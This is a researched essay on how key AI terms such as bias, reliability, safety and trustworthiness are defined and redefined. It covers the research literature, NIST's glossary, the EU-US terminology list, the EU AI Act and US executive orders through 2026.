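The study closest to a repeat of CSET's reading examines "bias", the word with the clearest double meaning. For *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research*, Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues (2026) searched for "bias" in titles, abstracts and keywords, and narrowed 16,464 results to 6,520 English-language AI articles published after 2000. They then used topic modelling, in which a program finds sets of words that tend to occur together, called topics, and treats each abstract as a mixture of them. This produced 39 topics. The researchers dropped 15 that changed between runs and six that were incoherent or irrelevant, leaving 18.

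Only three of the 18 topics fell under social and ethical bias, while five fell under algorithms, six under particular applications and four under data. One topic was about medical imaging, where a "bias field" is uneven brightness in a scan. Another was about the weights and biases of neural networks. In a third, bias meant a deliberate preference that helps a program search for solutions.

Topics differ in size, so three of the 18 topics don't necessarily account for a sixth of the articles, and ethical issues were among the three most prevalent. Jarrahi and colleagues class 11 of the topics, or 61%, as mainly technical. That is close to the share of nearly two-thirds that CSET found in its 50 abstracts, but one figure counts topics and the other counts papers, so the match may be a coincidence. It is more useful to know that technical meanings still dominate the list of topics in a collection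 that is 130 times as large and doesn't depend on the most cited papers of a single year. Jarrahi and colleagues also published how often their two coders agreed, which CSET did not. The coders agreed 75% of the time on whether a topic was relevant to bias, so the sorting took considerable judgment.

Papers on AI bias often leave the term undefined, even when its technical senses are excluded. Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, reviewed 189 papers about bias connected with human identity or with slanted content, drawn from ten years of leading AI and language-processing venues. Of these, 155 (82%) gave no working definition of bias. Most went straight to a mathematical measure, and 151 of the 189 looked at gender.

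It is unclear whether the habit of leaving the word undefined is fading. Ghosh and Wilson write in their summary that 94 of the 155 papers without a definition appeared in the last five years, but their introduction gives the figure as 74 of 136. By either count, more than half of these papers came out after a well-known 2020 review urged researchers to define the word.

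## 2023 to 2026: attempts to agree on definitions, and governments that changed them

In 2023, officials took two approaches to terms that people use in different ways. NIST compiled a glossary that records several meanings per term, while experts from the EU and the US drew up a joint list with one definition for each.

### A glossary that doesn't choose

In *The Language of Trustworthy AI* (2023), Atherton, Schwartz and colleagues explain how they compiled NIST's glossary. They began with a database in early 2022 and had about 500 terms by the autumn. Each term has room for up to five definitions, plus columns for legal definitions, synonyms and notes. They drew mainly on technical standards, NIST publications and academic work, but also used journalism and websites.

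The glossary has 511 terms, 218 of which have at least two definitions. Atherton and colleagues write that the aim is "not to declare one specific meaning" but to make people aware of the various meanings in use. A regulator and a bank could use such a glossary to discover that they mean different things by "explanation", but they would still have to decide which meaning applies to the bank's lending model.

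The other 293 terms have a single definition each, but that doesn't mean everyone agrees on them, since the compilers may have found no other. Where they found no written definition, they sometimes used that of a similar term, which is an odd choice for a glossary meant to show how meanings differ.

The project looks dormant, though NIST hasn't closed it. In July 2026, NIST still offered a beta version of the *Glossary* as a spreadsheet on its web page and promised a final release "at a later date".

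### A list that does

In May 2023, the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council, a forum for officials from both sides, published the *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence* with 65 terms. The council's experts picked terms that seemed essential for discussing the risks of AI. For many terms, they put a European definition next to an American one, then kept one of the two, merged them or wrote their own.

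| Term | European candidate | American candidate | Agreed definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Reducing the risk of accidents from badly designed or trained systems | Not endangering life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions | The American one |
| Reliability | Behaving as expected, even on new inputs | Later estimates are close to the first one | The European one |
| Bias | Repeatable errors that create unfair outcomes | Any systematic error; for fairness, one that favours privileged groups | A mixture, limited to unfair outcomes |

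The agreed definition of safety is nearly the same as NIST's, but the definition of reliability is different. Four months earlier, NIST had defined reliability as performing as required under stated conditions, yet the American candidate for the joint definition was a statistical one from the OECD. The European definition, which was adopted, covers new inputs, which NIST would count under robustness. A program that finds tumours only in scans from the hospital where it was trained could be reliable by NIST's definition but not by the joint one.

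The experts didn't aim for complete harmonisation, because the two legal systems might need different definitions. They also left out terms that legislators were defining at the time, to avoid interfering. As a result, the list omitted some of the terms that companies most needed certainty about.

For the second edition, the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council asked outside experts for comments in October and November 2023 and received 34 contributions. The working group amended 24 terms and added 13, some of which it had earlier set aside because of pending legislation. The group took the lack of comments on 24 of the original 65 terms as evidence of an emerging consensus. With only 34 contributions, the lack of comments could equally mean that nobody had got round to reviewing those terms.

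### Two entries under test

The second edition's entry for "trustworthy AI" combines the two sides' definitions. Trustworthy AI must be lawful, ethical and robust, as in the 2019 European guidelines, and its characteristics include NIST's seven groups, from "valid and reliable" to "fair with harmful bias managed".

This is an agreement on wording more than on substance. The entry keeps Europe's three broad components but replaces its seven detailed requirements with NIST's list. It omits the European requirements for human oversight and environmental well-being, though a separate entry on "human-centric AI" covers some of the same material. The word "lawful" also makes the definition depend on the country, so a system that complies with American law but breaks European law would be trustworthy only in the United States.

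The entry for "bias" has a different weakness. The second edition defines it as an AI system's "differential treatment of different groups" and has a separate entry for harmful bias. The separate entry is useful because differential treatment isn't always harmful. For example, a program may rightly recommend different doses for children and adults.

But the definition leaves out inductive bias and the biases in a neural network. It also leaves out systematic errors that affect everyone equally, such as a program overestimating every patient's weight by two kilograms. Most of the research papers on bias that CSET read use the technical senses, so an official who applied the agreed definition to research abstracts would misread many of them. One technical sense even appears in the first edition, where the American candidate definition of "model training" refers to finding the best "combination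 of weights and bias". The agreed definition would work better if the experts had called it the definition of bias *in discussions of fairness*, as their American source did.

This project has probably ended. The second edition came out with the council's sixth ministerial meeting, in April 2024. That seems to have been the last such meeting, and there is no sign of a third edition.

The two sides did better with the term "AI system". The second edition adopts the OECD's definition, roughly a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. The EU's AI Act, the bloc's main law on AI, uses almost the same wording, which is quoted in *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* (Ho and Caals, 2024). A shared definition therefore reached a binding law, though the credit belongs mainly to the OECD.

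### Objections to a single definition

Some researchers think it is a mistake to look for one definition of trust. In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023) criticise the European Commission's proposal for the Act for treating a system as trustworthy if its risks are acceptable. The proposal banned uses with "unacceptable" risks and required high-risk systems to pass an assessment before sale, which developers could often do themselves.

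Laux and colleagues object that experts may accept a risk that the people exposed to it don't. They mention a Dutch system that predicted welfare fraud in poor neighbourhoods, which the authorities stopped using after widespread criticism. They also argue that institutions have to earn trust over time, through continued checks and accountability, so nobody can determine whether a system is trustworthy when it goes on sale.

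Ho and Caals describe the final Act's requirements as "proxies of trustworthiness" within a wider system of rules, regulators and responsibilities. An inspector can't measure trustworthiness directly but can check documents and test results. The proxies vary with the level of risk, and the Act provides separate arrangements for trying out new systems under supervision.

This is a good defence of the Act, but it concedes part of the objection. A proxy for trustworthiness isn't a definition of it, and a system can satisfy the proxy without deserving trust. Ho and Caals themselves give the example of a hospital with excellent procedures whose staff don't care about the patients. *Beyond trustworthy AI* also points out that the Act promotes "trustworthy" AI in its first article but sets no explicit goal for human trust.

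*The epistemologies of trust*, the George Washington University paper, traces the disagreement to four worldviews. The technocratic view treats trust as something to measure, the relational view as a kind of social contract, and the critical view as a matter of power. The pragmatic view relies on everyday checks. If a hospital bought a program that ranks emergency patients by urgency, a technocrat might ask for its error rate, while someone with the relational view might ask whether nurses can question the ranking. A critic might ask who gains control over patients, and a pragmatist might try the program on a few familiar cases.

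The paper calls trust a "boundary object", a sociological term for something that groups can share but interpret differently. It recommends accepting several views of trust instead of trying to choose one. Tropmann-Frick, Gille and colleagues also warn of a mismatch between numerical indicators of trust and its various meanings.

The hospital still has to decide whether to buy the program, and pluralism doesn't help it do so. But people can agree on how to calculate an error rate without agreeing that a low one is enough. The objection is also much weaker for narrower terms. The EU-US list defines "data poisoning" as an attack that modifies training data to corrupt a model, a definition that a technocrat and a critic could probably both accept.

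Razin and Alexander, writing for people who test military systems, note that researchers have produced more than a hundred definitions of trust in technology, and suggest that a technical definition "may be inappropriate, if not impossible". They still give a working definition, recommend a shared glossary and want NIST to refine its own.

They do have a practical reason to want clearer terms. They distinguish trustworthiness, a property of the system, from trust, a state of mind in the person relying on it. In 2003, the American Patriot missile system shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. The operators had time to intervene but had been trained to trust the system. Testers who aim to increase trust could therefore make a system more dangerous, and should instead try to match people's trust to how well the system works.

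Razin and Alexander also illustrate why a glossary might help. They write that NIST and the US Department of Defense define system safety as the ability to switch off a system that misbehaves. But the words they quote come from the department's account of *governable* AI, and NIST's framework defines safety as the absence of danger. A system with a working off switch could still be unsafe under NIST's definition, because it could cause harm before anyone switched it off.

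These arguments count against a single definition of trust, which people may reasonably understand in different ways, but they don't justify leaving "reliability" undefined in a contract between a laboratory and a regulator.

### Two institutes drop "safety"

Governments meanwhile changed the vocabulary for political reasons. In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, a name it still uses, and changed its scope. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks, such as the use of AI to develop weapons, carry out cyberattacks or commit crimes, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

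The British institute also uses "security" differently from NIST. NIST means protecting the system itself, while the institute is largely concerned with protecting the public from what people might do with AI, or what AI systems might do themselves. A chatbot that nobody can hack is secure in NIST's sense, but if it helps its users make a biological weapon, it is still a security problem in the British sense.

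The US followed in June 2025, when the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center continued to test advanced models, but its priorities changed to emphasize national security risks and American competitiveness. The renaming didn't alter the definition of safety in NIST's framework.

### Revising the framework and redefining bias

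The Trump administration did want to alter the framework itself. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. GovCIO Media's *One Year Later* describes how agencies have turned several of the plan's more than 90 actions into programmes, but it is unclear how far NIST has got with these removals.

The deletions would mostly affect the framework's scope. In the 2023 text, NIST asks organisations to consider workforce diversity, equity and inclusion when they manage AI risks, and it could delete that passage without changing its definitions of reliability or safety. But its description of fairness mentions "equality and equity", so removing "equity" there would change how it describes one of the seven groups of characteristics.

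An executive order from the same month gave bias a new meaning in federal purchasing. It set out two "unbiased AI principles" for large language models. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, forbids developers from deliberately building in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

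This changes the definition, but only for models that federal agencies buy. A lending model that wrongly rejects more women than men has a harmful bias in NIST's sense, but the order isn't aimed at such cases. A chatbot that gives a slanted account of history violates the order's principles even if it treats every group of users alike. Some researchers also use "bias" to mean slanted content, so the order's meaning isn't new. But a supplier that promises the government an "unbiased" model now has to specify which kind of bias it means.

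In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance on the order, telling agencies to write the two principles into contracts and to obtain documents from suppliers, such as model descriptions and rules for acceptable use. Agencies therefore judge neutrality partly through transparency. They had until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. A June fact sheet from the White House, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), still lists the order among the president's actions.

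The same fact sheet describes a new memorandum on AI in national security that makes accountability a "central pillar". Commanders, directors and agency heads are responsible for meeting its obligations, in a chain of command up to the president. The American documents in CSET's five-country comparison called for a human to be accountable but had no process for naming one. The memorandum is more specific, at least for national security. However, it describes accountability to superiors and voters, which is of little direct help to someone harmed by a system.

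### From AI to SI

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", an order directing federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI". Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that existing legal definitions remain unchanged for now.

The EU and the US had come to share the OECD definition of AI, but that may not last. Mills (2026), in *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"*, reports that the order gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a definition for federal law. The deadline fell on 28 November. A definition that only renames AI would change little. One that required superhuman ability would exclude most of the systems that agencies use and would differ from the OECD's.

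"Superintelligence" already had a meaning, typically a hypothetical intellect that exceeds human abilities (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). Trump calls it "a much more accurate term" than artificial intelligence, while some experts consider it more aspirational than accurate (Terrill, 2026, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*). Trump's use of the word is much closer to Vizzini's mistake than most of what CSET found in research papers. A researcher who writes about controlling superintelligence and an agency that buys "SI" software mean different things by the word.

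Officials have adopted the term unevenly. In November, during a nationwide halt to flights, a reporter asked the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, whether AI might be to blame. Mullin replied that "we call it 'SI' around here". Hendrix (2026) thinks the exchange may have been half a joke (*Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*). In December, Giella found that some agencies were still using "AI".

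NIST complied quickly. Its main web page on the subject, *Super intelligence* (2017), was last modified the day after the order, though the description of its illustration still mentions "different areas of AI".

On 9 November, NIST published a draft terminology of attacks on machine learning. It succeeds a 2023 document from which the EU-US experts took their definition of data poisoning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) refers to "SI systems" throughout its summary but lists "artificial intelligence" among its keywords, which helps people who search for the old term find the document. NIST (2026) says the terminology is meant to establish "a common language" and is accepting comments until 18 December. So NIST is still working on shared definitions, at least for security, while the name of the whole subject changes.

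### European duties, now delayed

In the EU, the same vocabulary now has legal force. Software that assesses people's creditworthiness is usually high-risk under the AI Act. Its supplier must make it appropriately accurate and state its accuracy in the instructions. The software must also be robust, meaning as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and transparent enough for the bank to interpret its output and use it properly.

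The last of these duties covers much of what NIST calls interpretability. A different part of the Act requires suppliers of chatbots to ensure people know they are dealing with a machine, which is closer to NIST's transparency. The Act therefore uses "transparency" for two duties, owed to different people. Companies can cope with this because the Act specifies what each duty involves, even though its list of definitions doesn't include accuracy, robustness or transparency.

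The EU's AI Act doesn't specify what level of accuracy is enough. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting technical standards to fill in such details, including a two-part "AI trustworthiness framework". One part covers record-keeping, transparency and human oversight, and the other covers accuracy and robustness. The standards are voluntary, but once the EU has formally recognised them, companies that follow them will be presumed to meet the corresponding legal duties. The engineers drafting the standards may therefore have more influence over what "robust" means in practice than the experts who wrote the EU-US list.

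The EU postponed the high-risk requirements partly because the standards were late. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, gives suppliers of AI for uses such as credit scoring until 2 December 2027 to comply, instead of August 2026. Suppliers of AI in products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028, a year later than before. The postponement doesn't redefine accuracy, robustness or transparency.
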